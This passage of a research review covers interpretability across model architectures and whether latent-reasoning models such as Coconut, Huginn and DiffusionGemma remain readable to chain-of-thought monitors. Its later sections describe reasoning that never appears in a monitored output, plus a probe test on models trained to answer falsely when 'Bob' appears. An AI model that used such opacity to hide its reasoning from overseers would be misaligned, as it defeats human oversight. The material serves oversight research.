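Something similar happened with a model trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes did poorly at identifying whether a stone was black or white. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes for "my stone or yours" then reached 99% accuracy in the fourth of seven layers. Since the players normally alternate, a stone's colour depends on both whose stone it is and whose turn it is, in the same way as the feature above. The model represented the board in a simple form, but the researchers had first probed for the wrong property.

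*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes two claims: that a model writes its features as directions and adds them up, and that a linear step can read each feature back out even though the directions overlap and interfere. The paper proves a gap between what linear and nonlinear decoding can recover. The theorem is about reading features out, so it doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can recover everything the model adds to the stream.

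Saurez and colleagues also acknowledge that the theorem may not hold for features that only control attention, because an attention head computes its attention weights by multiplying two activations together, which isn't a linear step.

### A network with a nonlinear output

Researchers tested whether linear readouts matter by training a two-layer transformer to divide modulo 97. In this arithmetic, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. They replaced the usual linear output layer with an MLP and trained a separate linear probe on the same hidden vectors, without letting the probe's training affect those vectors. The MLP reached about 95% accuracy on new problems, but the probe reached about 20%. Guessing would give about 1%, so the probe still recovered some information about the answer.

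In some runs the network developed a circular code, and in those runs the linear probe succeeded as well. Every nonzero remainder modulo 97 is a power of 5, and dividing one power by another subtracts the exponents. If each number lies on a circle at an angle proportional to its exponent, division becomes a rotation. A linear layer can read such a circle by giving answer j the weights (cos θⱼ, sin θⱼ). The score for a point at angle θₖ is then

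cos θₖ cos θⱼ + sin θₖ sin θⱼ = cos(θₖ − θⱼ)

which is largest when j = k.

The network kept its additive stream and the linear steps in its attention heads, so those parts alone evidently don't guarantee that a linear probe can read the answer. This supports the view that the output layer matters, but the test is limited because the paper doesn't report the number of runs or include a comparison with a linear output layer. We would learn little about the answer itself from that comparison, since an accurate linear output layer is already a successful linear probe. Probing for a quantity that the network computes on the way to the answer would be more informative.

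Even though the output is nonlinear, someone who has the weights can run the model's own MLP on the hidden vectors and get the answer with 95% accuracy. Finding properties that the MLP doesn't output would be harder.

### Architecture or training

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) instead attribute linear structure to training on next-token prediction and to gradient descent's tendency to settle on certain solutions among the many that fit the data. The division experiment doesn't decide between the two explanations, because the circle appeared in some runs but not others. It should have appeared in every run if training always produced it, and in none if only a linear readout could. Saurez and colleagues regard the explanations as complementary.

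Architecture can't fully explain linear structure, which also varies within a single design. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* describes research on facts made up of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "France, capital, Paris". Models tended to represent the relation linearly only when the subject and object often occurred together in the training data. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), a one-layer model learned to separate true from false statements in distinct phases of training, with no change to its architecture.

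That separation appeared only after normalisation, the step that rescales a vector before the next operation uses it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) notes that interpretability researchers often leave this step out of their equations. But it can affect what a probe finds. Suppose that true statements produce the vector (1, 0) and false ones produce (1, 3) or (1, −3). No linear probe can separate true from false, because the true vector lies halfway between the two false ones. Dividing each vector by its length leaves (1, 0) unchanged and turns the others into (0.32, 0.95) and (0.32, −0.95), so a probe can now separate them using the first number alone. Saurez and colleagues prove that normalisation generally preserves an existing direction. In this example it also creates one, which a researcher who probes only the unnormalised stream would miss.

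### Models without attention

Changing the architecture of a whole language model is a more practical test. In a transformer, the cost of attention grows with the square of the text's length. Mamba and RWKV avoid this by carrying a state of fixed size from token to token. In simplified form, Mamba's update is

hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ

yₜ = C hₜ

where x is the input, h the state and y the output. With A = 0.5, B = 1 and inputs of 8, 0 and 0, the state is 8, then 4, then 2. Mamba sets A, B and C according to the current input, so it can preserve some information and let the rest fade. It also has a small convolution that mixes each token with the few before it.

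An inspector loses the attention table, but every token still has its own residual stream.

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried three methods on these models. One was steering, in which they averaged the difference between activations for examples that did and didn't show a behaviour, then added a multiple of that difference to the stream. The largest change in the probability of any behaviour was 0.15 for a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters and 0.2 for a similar transformer pretrained on the same dataset. Some behaviours, such as sycophancy, hardly changed in either. In a larger comparison, steering changed some behaviours less in RWKV than in Llama 2, but more predictably.

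Changing a model's recurrent state, which has no counterpart in a transformer, also steered its output. Adding a vector to RWKV's state just before it replied made it tell a story in French. Changing both the state and the residual stream had a slightly larger effect than changing either alone, but a smaller effect than the two separate effects added together.

The tuned lens uses a linear correction, trained separately for each layer, so that the output layer can turn an intermediate vector into a guess at the next token. Paulo and colleagues found that these guesses improved steadily with depth in recurrent models, as they do in transformers. In Mamba's earliest layers, though, the lens mostly returned the current token instead of the next one. They attribute this to Mamba using the same matrix to convert tokens into vectors and back. Someone who didn't know about this design choice could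 mistake the result for a property of recurrent models.

For the last test, they trained models to answer questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained the name "Bob". They fitted linear probes on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt, where the models answered truthfully, then tested them on hard questions with "Bob". The most accurate type of probe scored 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on the transformer, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A detector that flagged the "Bob" questions as unusual did slightly worse on Mamba than on the transformer.

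### Name completion in Mamba

Unlike Paulo and colleagues, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for circuits. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, they studied a model with 370 million parameters on a harder version of name completion, in which a sentence introduces three people and two of them then give something to the third. The model picked the right name about 96% of the time on their templates.

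They used a form of patching that changes only what one layer receives from another:

new input to layer j = old input − output of layer i + output of layer i in the altered run

This works because the stream is a sum. If three earlier layers contribute 3, 5 and 2 to a number in the stream, replacing the 5 with 1 changes the total from 10 to 6 without changing the other two contributions.

Several experiments pointed to layer 39 of 48 as a bottleneck. The researchers searched for small sets of layers that could do the task if only those layers passed task-relevant information between tokens, and every set they found included layer 39. Its convolution moved information about each name one position forward, into the state update for the next word, so looking only at the name's own position would have missed it. The researchers don't know why the model does this.

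They then computed an average vector for each name at that position. Subtracting one name's average and adding another's changed the answer as intended more than 95% of the time, which is good evidence that the layer represents names as directions. Averages from the first three name positions were interchangeable. Names that appeared a second time in the prompt had a different representation at that second appearance.

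Layer 39 sent almost all the useful information to the final token. Cutting its connections to every other token reduced the circuit's accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.8%. The researchers learned less about the recurrence itself. They plotted the quantity that controls how much Mamba adds to its state or removes from it, but didn't find the plots very insightful.

### What Mamba and RWKV share with transformers

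Much of this success was to be expected, because none of these methods needs attention. Steering adds a vector to the stream, the tuned lens reads the stream through the output layer, and the patching method replaces one term of a sum. Paulo and colleagues point out that the tuned lens depends on layers that add to a stream and normalise only their own inputs, which Mamba and RWKV share with modern transformers. Mamba and RWKV also have linear output layers, so they meet most of the conditions in Saurez and colleagues' theorem.

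The transfer studies therefore show that several current methods work in models without attention. They don't show whether those methods would work without an additive stream, because both models have one. Researchers have, however, traced circuits in InceptionV1, the older network with the curve detectors, which has no additive stream. Barez and colleagues recall that researchers in 2015 and 2016 also found readable neurons in recurrent networks, including some that tracked quotation marks and brackets. Inspection in general doesn't require an additive stream, but methods that split the stream into its layers' contributions do.

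Barez and colleagues also list open questions about recurrent states, including how they store information, whether they represent more features than they have dimensions, and how to trace an effect through many updates. Researchers can avoid some of these questions by studying the token-by-token stream, but if a long text has passed through a small state, part of the explanation must lie in that state.

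### Sharing keys and values

Smaller changes to a transformer can also affect what inspection finds. An attention head computes three vectors for each token. The query represents what the token is looking for, the key determines how well it matches other tokens' queries, and the value is the information it passes on. With the vectors stacked into tables Q, K and V, and d numbers in each query, the head computes

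softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. In multi-head attention, each head has its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values. For example, Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads and 2 key-value heads in each layer, so it stores a sixth as many keys and values while it generates text.

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared three Qwen2.5 models with three Pythia models, which use multi-head attention. He disabled the heads that mattered most, one after another, until performance had fallen by 80%. The first two columns of numbers below are his, for the models closest in size. The last column multiplies the Qwen figures by six, assuming that each step disabled a whole key-value head, as his explanation implies:

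| Task | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B, in query heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a name | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 22 | 6 | 36 |
| Recalling facts | 50 | 1 | 6 |

Venkatesh concludes that grouped-query attention concentrates circuits into a few heads and makes large models easier to study. But when circuits are counted in query heads, the Qwen circuit is smaller only for facts. It is also doubtful that the most important head is a circuit for these tasks. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, that head is in the first layer for both names and facts, and disabling it removes half of that layer's attention, which may simply damage the input to the rest of the model. However, the model favoured the wrong name afterwards, so it could still recognise names to some extent. Disabling the same head on unrelated text would show how general the damage is.

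The two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and, for the factual questions, prompt format. Venkatesh acknowledges that isolating the effect of the attention type would require identically trained models that differ only in whether they share keys and values.

### Comparing whole representations

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems. Their main measure was centred kernel alignment, or CKA. If each row of X is one model's activation vector for a problem, each row of Y is another model's, and each column has a mean of zero, then

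CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. It measures whether problems that look similar to one model also look similar to the other. Suppose that one model represents four problems by the numbers 1, 1, −1 and −1, and another by −3, −3, 3 and 3. Both divide the problems into the same pairs, so CKA is 1. A model with 1, −1, 1 and −1 divides them differently, and its CKA with either of the others is 0. Rotating a model's activations doesn't change the result, and the two models can have different numbers of dimensions.

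Usama and Chang split each model at the first layer where a linear probe could predict better than chance whether the model's answer would be right. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models encode questions similarly but reason towards answers differently, so findings about late layers are unlikely to transfer. The size of the drop is uncertain, because the paper also reports an average of 0.917 for deep layers.

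A high CKA can also occur without learning. Untrained models had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. Much of the similarity therefore seems to come from the input and the shared architecture.

The study also distinguishes between information a probe can read and information a model uses. A probe trained to predict one model's correct answers was right 66% of the time on other models, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions that carried this information changed at most 5.5% of answers on average. Saurez and colleagues' theorem concerns features that a later step could read but doesn't show that any later step depends on them.

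### Whether the two studies conflict

Usama and Chang also disabled single attention heads in six models. Disabling the most influential head changed 43–63% of answers in the models they label multi-head, but only 20% in those they label grouped-query. This seems to contradict Venkatesh, who found that single heads matter more under grouped-query attention.

The labels probably explain the disagreement. Usama and Chang list Qwen-1.5B and Qwen-3B as multi-head models, whereas Venkatesh describes the whole Qwen2.5 family as grouped-query. With his classification, the figures are:

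| Attention type | Largest effect of one head |
|---|---|
| Grouped-query | 20%, 20%, 43%, 63% |
| Multi-head | 43%, 47% |

The two types no longer differ clearly. Both studies also found a very influential head in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the only model size they both tested in this way.

The experiments also differed in scope. Venkatesh searched every layer, while Usama and Chang tested heads at three depths on 30 problems and could easily have missed the most important head. Neither study shows that grouped-query attention makes models easier or harder to inspect.

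### Recognising the same circuit in another model

A method can transfer between models even if its findings don't. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two models use the same algorithm without having to describe that algorithm. They make variants of each model by changing parts that don't contribute to the task. If the models share an algorithm, a variant of one should look about as similar to the other model as to the model it was made from.

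They first checked this on small transformers they had built to test whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, some by sorting and others by counting. On a scale where 1 means two models are indistinguishable under the comparison, models that used different sorting methods scored 0.43 against each other on average, while sorting models scored 0.01 against counting models. On name completion, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored only 0.13 against each other, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. Both families are transformers with multi-head attention, so similar architectures don't guarantee similar algorithms.

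*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways in which circuits in two models can correspond: in what they do, where they are, when they develop, how they connect to other parts, and how they are arranged geometrically. Trott compared nine training runs for each of four small Pythia models. Heads that attend to the previous token appeared after about 1,000 training steps in nearly all the runs, but their positions varied much more than their timing. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, like the order of hidden units, so a head's number in one model doesn't show where its counterpart is in another, and researchers have to find the counterpart by what it does.

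## Models that reason without written steps

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe a model's written reasoning as an opportunity for safety, because monitors can check it for signs of planned misbehaviour. They also call this opportunity fragile and ask developers to consider how development decisions affect it. Architecture is one of those decisions, because a standard transformer can do only a limited amount of step-by-step work before it has to write something down.

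### Why a standard model has to write

Inside a transformer, information moves up through the layers and from earlier tokens to later ones, but never from a higher layer to a lower one. Only the token just chosen returns from the top to the bottom, as the model's next input.

Suppose a model has four layers, each of which can do one step of arithmetic. Working out ((3 + 4) × 2 − 5) × 3 + 1 takes five steps, with the results 7, 14, 9, 27 and 28. In one pass the model only reaches 27, so it has to write "27" and do the last step on its next pass. Real layers don't match single steps so neatly, but any calculation with enough steps that depend on one another runs into the same limit.

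A token also carries little information. A choice among 131,072 tokens conveys at most 17 bits, while a vector of 2,048 sixteen-bit numbers can hold 32,768 bits. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) note in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* that the information lost in converting vectors to tokens gives developers a reason to pass vectors instead.

Models can also become less dependent on written steps as they improve. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models before their release and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing out any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best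 earlier model in the tests had managed problems that would take about 6 minutes.

The news report links the trend to growing capability. The abstract of the technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), doesn't mention architecture. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) names architecture as one of several causes. Some architectural changes improved reasoning without written steps, but so did making the base model better at predicting text. We therefore can't tell from the 40-minute result alone whether a new architecture was responsible.

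### Designs that loosen the limit

An ordinary model computes a final vector h, uses it to choose a token, and looks up that token's vector as its next input. Two research models, Coconut and CODI, can skip the choice:

ordinary model: next input = vector of the token chosen from h

Coconut: next input = h

CODI: next input = g(h), where g is a small trained network

A special marker starts the latent steps, the model runs a fixed number of them (six in the studies below), and another marker returns it to writing text. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) explains that Coconut and CODI both learn from written solutions. Coconut starts out writing its steps, and training gradually replaces them with latent ones. CODI trains alongside a version that writes its steps, and learns to match that version's hidden state at a key token.

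Looped models reuse a block of layers several times before producing each token. Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters, has two layers that process the input, four that it repeats, and two that prepare the output. With 16 passes through the loop, each token goes through 2 + 4 × 16 + 2 = 68 layers, although the model stores the weights of only eight.

Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, divide these models by what enters each pass. In a carry loop, the prompt enters once and afterwards exists only in the running state:

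h ← f(h)

In a re-read loop, such as Huginn's, the state starts as random noise and the encoded prompt e enters again on every pass:

s ← f(s, e)

Diffusion language models remove the left-to-right order. DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind released in 2026, works on a canvas of 256 positions:

1. It fills every position with a random token.
2. It processes the whole canvas at once, with attention running in both directions, and computes a probability for every possible token at every position.
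3. It draws a token at each position, keeps the ones it is most certain of and puts new random tokens in the remaining places.
4. For each position it also averages the vectors of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and adds a transformed version of this average to the next round's input.
5. It repeats the process, up to 48 times but usually 12 to 16.

If "cat" has the vector (4, 0) and probability 0.75, and "dog" has the vector (0, 4) and probability 0.25, their weighted average is (3, 1). So the next round receives both possibilities, even though the canvas can show only one word. For longer answers, the model adds the finished canvas to the prompt and starts a new one.

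### The logit lens

The usual way to read a latent vector is the logit lens, which treats the vector as if it were the model's final one. It normalises the vector h and multiplies it by W, the matrix that the model uses for its output:

scores = normalise(h) · W

The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the researcher looks at the highest. (The tuned lens, used on Mamba and RWKV, is a variant.)

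The lens works only if the intermediate vector uses the same direction for each token as the final vector. Suppose the output direction for "6" is (1, 0) and the one for "7" is (0, 1). Ignoring normalisation, the vector (3, 1) gives "6" a score of 3 and "7" a score of 1. Now suppose one layer stores the same content rotated by 90 degrees, as (−1, 3), and the next layer rotates it back. The model's output is unchanged, but the lens gives "7" the higher score when applied between those two layers.

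The lens also returns only individual tokens, so it can show "30" but not an instruction like "subtract this from the total later", which no single token expresses.

Coconut is well suited to the lens because each latent step comes from the final layer, whose output normally determines the next token. Olszowiec and colleagues note that every pass in a looped model ends at the same point in the network as the final pass, so the model's own output layers can decode each one. Both designs keep a vocabulary at the output, which is built-in structure just as a pixel grid is.

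### Recovering steps from Coconut and CODI

Dilgren and Wiegreffe fine-tuned GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B to reason in latent steps on three sets of problems. They first checked whether the models needed these steps, by inserting the end marker early and seeing whether the answer changed.

Two of the sets contain logic puzzles about chains of categories, such as "every cat is a mammal". On these puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer without any latent steps, while models that write their reasoning needed 47–98% of it to reach their answer. Coconut had outperformed models that answer immediately on one of these sets, but it had also trained on worked solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe then trained single models to answer immediately, after latent steps or after written reasoning. On both sets, immediate answers and answers after latent steps scored within 0.4 percentage points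 of each other. Explaining the latent steps would therefore have revealed very little about how the models solved these puzzles.

The models did need their latent steps to solve arithmetic word problems. One problem describes three crossword puzzles that take 10 minutes each and eight sudoku puzzles that take 5 minutes each. The expected steps are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. Dilgren and Wiegreffe took the ten highest-scoring tokens at every latent step. They then worked backwards from the answer, searching these tokens for each result and the numbers that produced it.

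In the latent steps of the GPT-2-based Coconut model, the researchers found the standard solution for 54% of the problems the model got right. This rose to 65% when they accepted other valid solutions, and to 93% when they also let the search take starting numbers from the question. With both allowances, the search found solutions for 65–71% of the problems the other three models got right, but this fell to 8–17% when it couldn't take numbers from the question. These models' latent steps contained intermediate results but usually not the numbers used to calculate them.

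With ten tokens per step, some matches could be coincidental, so the search also covered solutions to other problems of the same length. It found at least one of five such solutions in only 2–8% of cases. This comparison slightly favors the method, because numbers from another problem are less likely to appear in the question. The search also found the expected solution in 24–36% of the problems the model answered wrongly, usually with a wrong solution represented more strongly.

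Another method, which needs no known solution, is to guess a calculation that could explain the number at a latent step, then change one number in the prompt and check whether the step changes as predicted. For example, changing the eight sudoku puzzles to nine should change the step from "40" to "45". In Coconut based on GPT-2, this confirmed a full chain of steps for 93% of correct answers when at least one of three such changes had to succeed, and for 67% when all three had to. The rates were much lower in Coconut based on Llama, by up to 49 percentage points.

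### Whether the readable steps do the work

Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues (2026) object in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* that a pattern in the latent steps may have nothing to do with latent reasoning. They compared Coconut and CODI with a control that follows Coconut's training schedule but has no recurrence. Its "thoughts" are fixed learned tokens, and no vector feeds back from one to the next.

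Earlier work had found that on puzzles like the category chains, Coconut's latent steps first spread probability over several branches and then concentrated it on the right one, which researchers had interpreted as a search. The control showed the same pattern. A version of Coconut that kept the recurrence but was trained on a partly shuffled schedule showed the reverse. On arithmetic, the control's positions matched the expected intermediate numbers more often than CODI's latent steps did.

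Aswal and colleagues then removed the thoughts at test time and measured accuracy:

| Model | Puzzles | Puzzles, no thoughts | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, no thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, altered schedule | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Control without recurrence | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

On arithmetic, Coconut and CODI depend on their latent steps, which agrees with Dilgren and Wiegreffe's early-stopping test. Oddly, the altered Coconut did better without its latent steps, but they could still influence its answer. When Aswal and colleagues copied all of them into a run on a different problem, the model's output moved strongly towards the answer to the original problem.

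Removing from the vectors the few directions to which the model's error was most sensitive hurt arithmetic in every model, while removing the same number of random directions did almost nothing. These directions may not be the ones that the logit lens reads.

Aswal and colleagues conclude that latent thoughts are "hidden computation, not hidden explanation". This is compatible with the recovered solutions, which Dilgren and Wiegreffe say may not be what the model uses. Changing the prompt shows that the number at a latent step changes with the calculation, but not that any later step uses that number. A direct test would be to replace the "30" inside a latent step with "36" and see whether the answer becomes 76. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work on latent reasoning in which patching changed the output as expected, so the model probably uses the readable numbers at least some of the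 time.

### Reading a loop

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for intermediate steps in Huginn using the logit lens and a "coda lens", which sends the vector through the model's last two layers before decoding it. On arithmetic questions, the two lenses gave opposite results depending on where in the loop they were applied.

After the fourth layer of the loop, the logit lens returned tokens such as "unity", "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens decoded the same vector into digits. After the first layer, the logit lens returned mostly digits and the coda lens returned words like "answer" and "clarification". Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer is unusual because its output has to work as input to both the next pass and the final layers.

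Someone using only one of these lenses could therefore have concluded that part of the loop was unreadable. The coda lens works at the point where the model exits the loop, which fits the idea that a lens needs to take its input from the point where the output layers were trained to receive theirs.

Lu and colleagues then took 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly, such as 2 × 3 + 1. If the model worked in steps, the intermediate result, 6, should become prominent before the final answer, 7. Both rose quickly in the first few passes, with the final answer usually ahead. In most examples, the two swapped order around the sixth pass. The researchers leave open what this means.

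Huginn may not have been doing much step-by-step reasoning. It got only 19% of the full set of three-number questions right. When it answered school word problems without writing out steps, going from 4 to 32 passes raised its accuracy from 3.1% to 4.9%, and further passes didn't help. With written steps, it reached at least 24.9%. Failing to find a chain of reasoning in Huginn is therefore weak evidence about what we would find in a looped model that reasons well.

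Olszowiec and colleagues ran a broader study, applying five methods to eight looped models from four families. The methods tested how far the state moves on each pass, when the predicted token stops changing, which pass predicts best, whether attention heads change what they do, and how noise affects the loop.

In six of the eight models, 76–89% of the tokens in an answer were decided after the first pass. In Huginn, only 33% were decided by then, and it took 8 to 11 of its 16 passes to reach 90%. These averages cover every token of the answer, and many tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict, so they don't show that hard steps are also decided that early.

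More passes didn't always improve predictions. The two basic Ouro models, trained with four passes, predicted the next token of mathematics problems best at the third or fourth pass. Ouro models trained to reason generally did best at the first or second. Someone who read only the last pass could miss an earlier correct prediction that the loop had overwritten.

In all eight models, attention heads largely kept the same function from one pass through the loop to the next, at least in the layer that Olszowiec and colleagues examined. This is the most useful result for circuit research, because if a head's function changed between passes, researchers would have to label it separately for every pass.

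In the noise test, re-read loops kept their normal rates of fluent answers and refusals even when the noise added to the starting state was 50 times as large as the state. These loops are trained to start from noise, and they receive the prompt again on every pass. Carry loops broke down when the noise was four times as large as the state, and sometimes wrote fluent text unrelated to the prompt. Researchers who patch the starting state would therefore learn little about a re-read loop, and in a carry loop they could erase the model's information about the prompt.

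### How transparent DiffusionGemma is

Engels and colleagues measured how much unreadable work each design allows by its opaque serial depth. This is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations that doesn't pass through a state people can read. They calculated upper bounds for a text of about 256,000 tokens:

| Model | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B, which writes one token at a time | 21,235 |
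| DiffusionGemma, if the states between rounds are readable | 23,571 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they are not | 608,016 |

The last figure is 28.6 times the first. It assumes all 48 rounds, and would be about a third as large with the usual 12 to 16. If people can read what passes between rounds, it falls to 1.1 times the first.

The canvas is text, so the doubt concerns the averaged vectors. Engels and colleagues removed most of the information in these vectors by keeping only the token probabilities above 3% and setting all the others equal to each other. DiffusionGemma still did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. Keeping only the eight most likely tokens at each position also worked.

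They then checked what the surviving tokens were, using 800 prompts from real users. Even in the first rounds, more than 85% of the tokens above 3% matched, or were close in meaning to, a word that ended up in the same position or up to ten positions away. With 21 positions and 50 similar tokens for each, about a thousand tokens could count as a match, so common words may sometimes match by chance. Still, most of what passes between rounds seems to be guesses about the final text.

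The vectors are readable partly because the model makes them by averaging token vectors. Such an average lies in the space that the vocabulary spans, so the logit lens suits it. Engels and colleagues report struggling to get the logit lens to work well on the layers inside a round, where nothing forces the activations to be averages of token vectors.

Knowing what each state contains is not the same as knowing how the model got from one to the next. Any position can change in any round, so a later word can influence an earlier one. Their case studies include several things that a left-to-right model can't do:

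- Asked to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, the model was nearly certain after one round that everything past position 55 would be blank. The answer came to 50 tokens.
- Asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer before the reasoning, it first put 9. After filling in the reasoning further down, it went back and changed the 9 to 8.
- Before that, it gave roughly equal probability to two versions of the whole sentence, one with a single-digit answer and one with a two-digit answer, which would push every later word along by one place.
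- When writing code, it often settled the main loop before the variables that come earlier in the program.

In another case, the model had to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, writing "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. The model sometimes put in the digit 3, used it to work out the following terms and only then replaced it with "Gold". Saving the canvas after each round would reveal the 3, which a monitor that reads only the final answer would miss.

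Engels and colleagues also tested how well a monitor reading the output of DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 could infer, for example, whether a hint in the prompt had affected the answer. The two models were about equally easy to monitor. Most of these answers filled many canvases, though, and DiffusionGemma works left to right from one canvas to the next, like any other model. A larger canvas would leave more room for reasoning that doesn't appear in the finished text.

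### How much the results owe to text

The Coconut and CODI models in these studies were small, with 124 million to about a billion parameters. DiffusionGemma has 26 billion, so small size can't fully explain the encouraging results. But all of these models learned to produce text, and Coconut and CODI learned their latent steps from written solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that their success may result from that training, and that the logit lens may fail on models that learn latent reasoning from the start.

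Lam-Muir (2026), in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, studied a looped model with 30 million parameters that had learned 2,000 invented facts about 200 entities but had not been trained on human language. Questions could chain up to ten facts, in a form similar to "who is the teacher of the neighbour of A?". Longer chains took more passes through the loop, from a median of one for the shortest to four for the longest, which suggests that the loop was working towards the answer. However, the entities in the middle of the chain never became readable through the model's vocabulary.

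Linear probes didn't reveal much more. Lam-Muir's *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) trained them to predict the final answer before the model gave it. The best accuracy was 10.2% among 40 possible answers, compared with 4.6% for an untrained model.

This result fits the warning, but it comes from one very small model in an artificial world. Huginn is harder to explain this way, because it trained on ordinary text and still showed no clear sequence of steps. Unlike both of these models, Coconut and CODI learned to replace written steps with latent ones. They also have a different architecture, so these studies can't separate the effect of training from the effect of architecture. Training the same looped model with and without written solutions would separate the two.

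Larger latent reasoners also start from text. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence*, trained a version of Qwen3-8B, called SWITCH, to move in and out of latent reasoning as it writes. They compared it with other methods on the same base model, using a set of 500 mathematics problems:

| Method | Accuracy | Visible tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 11.3% | 14 |
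| Coconut | 46.6% | 10 |
| CODI | 48.3% | 10 |
| SWITCH | 79.3% | 1,721 |
| Written reasoning | 80.6% | 2,079 |

SWITCH nearly matched the accuracy of written reasoning, but it still wrote 83% as much text. It marks where each stretch of latent reasoning begins and ends, which gives researchers a place to intervene. Yang and colleagues found that what happens in these stretches affects the answer, mostly through the first transition into latent mode. Models that do almost all their reasoning in vectors are still far less accurate, so we don't yet know whether an accurate one would be readable.

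### Readers trained to translate activations

If a model's vectors no longer correspond to its vocabulary, an inspector could train another model to translate them. Engels and colleagues name two such methods as possible successors to the logit lens. An activation oracle is a language model trained to explain another model's activations. A natural language autoencoder also describes activations in text. The text replaces the list of numbers in a sparse autoencoder, so a description is good if the original vector can be rebuilt from it.

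These trained readers should depend less on the model's architecture. If someone rotates every vector, a reader can undo the rotation in its own first layer and produce the same text as before, much as a transformer's layers can absorb a rotation of the residual stream. The logit lens can't adjust in this way, because it always uses the model's own output matrix. A trained reader also isn't limited to one token at a time, so it could in principle describe a plan or a comparison. The theorem about linear readouts wouldn't restrict it, because it can apply nonlinear steps.

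This flexibility can produce misleading accounts. A language model can write a sensible account of a word problem from a few clues about its topic, whether or not the activations contain the solution. An autoencoder might rebuild the activation vector well by packing details into odd wording that misleads a person. Researchers should therefore also test a trained reader on randomised models, as Heap and colleagues did with descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, to see whether its accounts depend on anything the model has learned. Aswal and colleagues cite a case, involving a different reading method, in which the text suggested that the model used a strategy that interventions didn't support.

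Researchers could train a tool to translate activation vectors into text using a model that reasons sometimes in writing and sometimes in vectors, and use the written steps to partly check the translations. If a model had never written down its reasoning, they would have to test each translation by changing the activation and checking whether they can predict what the model does next.

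## Whether future models will have less built-in structure

The computer scientist Rich Sutton gave the best-known reason to expect less built-in structure in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of computation have done better by a large margin than methods that rely on human knowledge. He attributes this to the falling cost of computing. Computing power hardly changes during a single research project, so building in expert knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. A little later, much more computing power is available, and methods that can use it outperform the others.

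One of Sutton's examples is the chess program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to use the special structure of chess. Sutton sees the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

An architectural prior is also a piece of human knowledge, so we might expect designers to remove priors as computing gets cheaper. The vision example only partly supports this, because the networks that replaced hand-designed feature detectors were convolutional. They learned their features but still had a pixel grid built into their design. In his notes on the essay, Michael Nielsen names search and learning as the main general methods Sutton has in mind, and a network can learn with or without a grid.

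Some structure also saves computation. In a text of 100,000 tokens, a layer in which every token attends to all earlier ones makes about 5 billion comparisons. If each token attends only to the nearest 1,000, the layer makes about 100 million. Assuming that nearby words matter most lets designers handle longer texts with the same amount of computation, so Sutton's argument could even be a reason to keep that assumption.

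### Three meanings of "more general"

People who predict more general models may mean any of three things:

- **Fewer assumptions about the input.** The Perceiver, which can take in pixels in any order, is more general in this sense than a convolutional network.
- **More kinds of input.** One model may accept text, images and sound.
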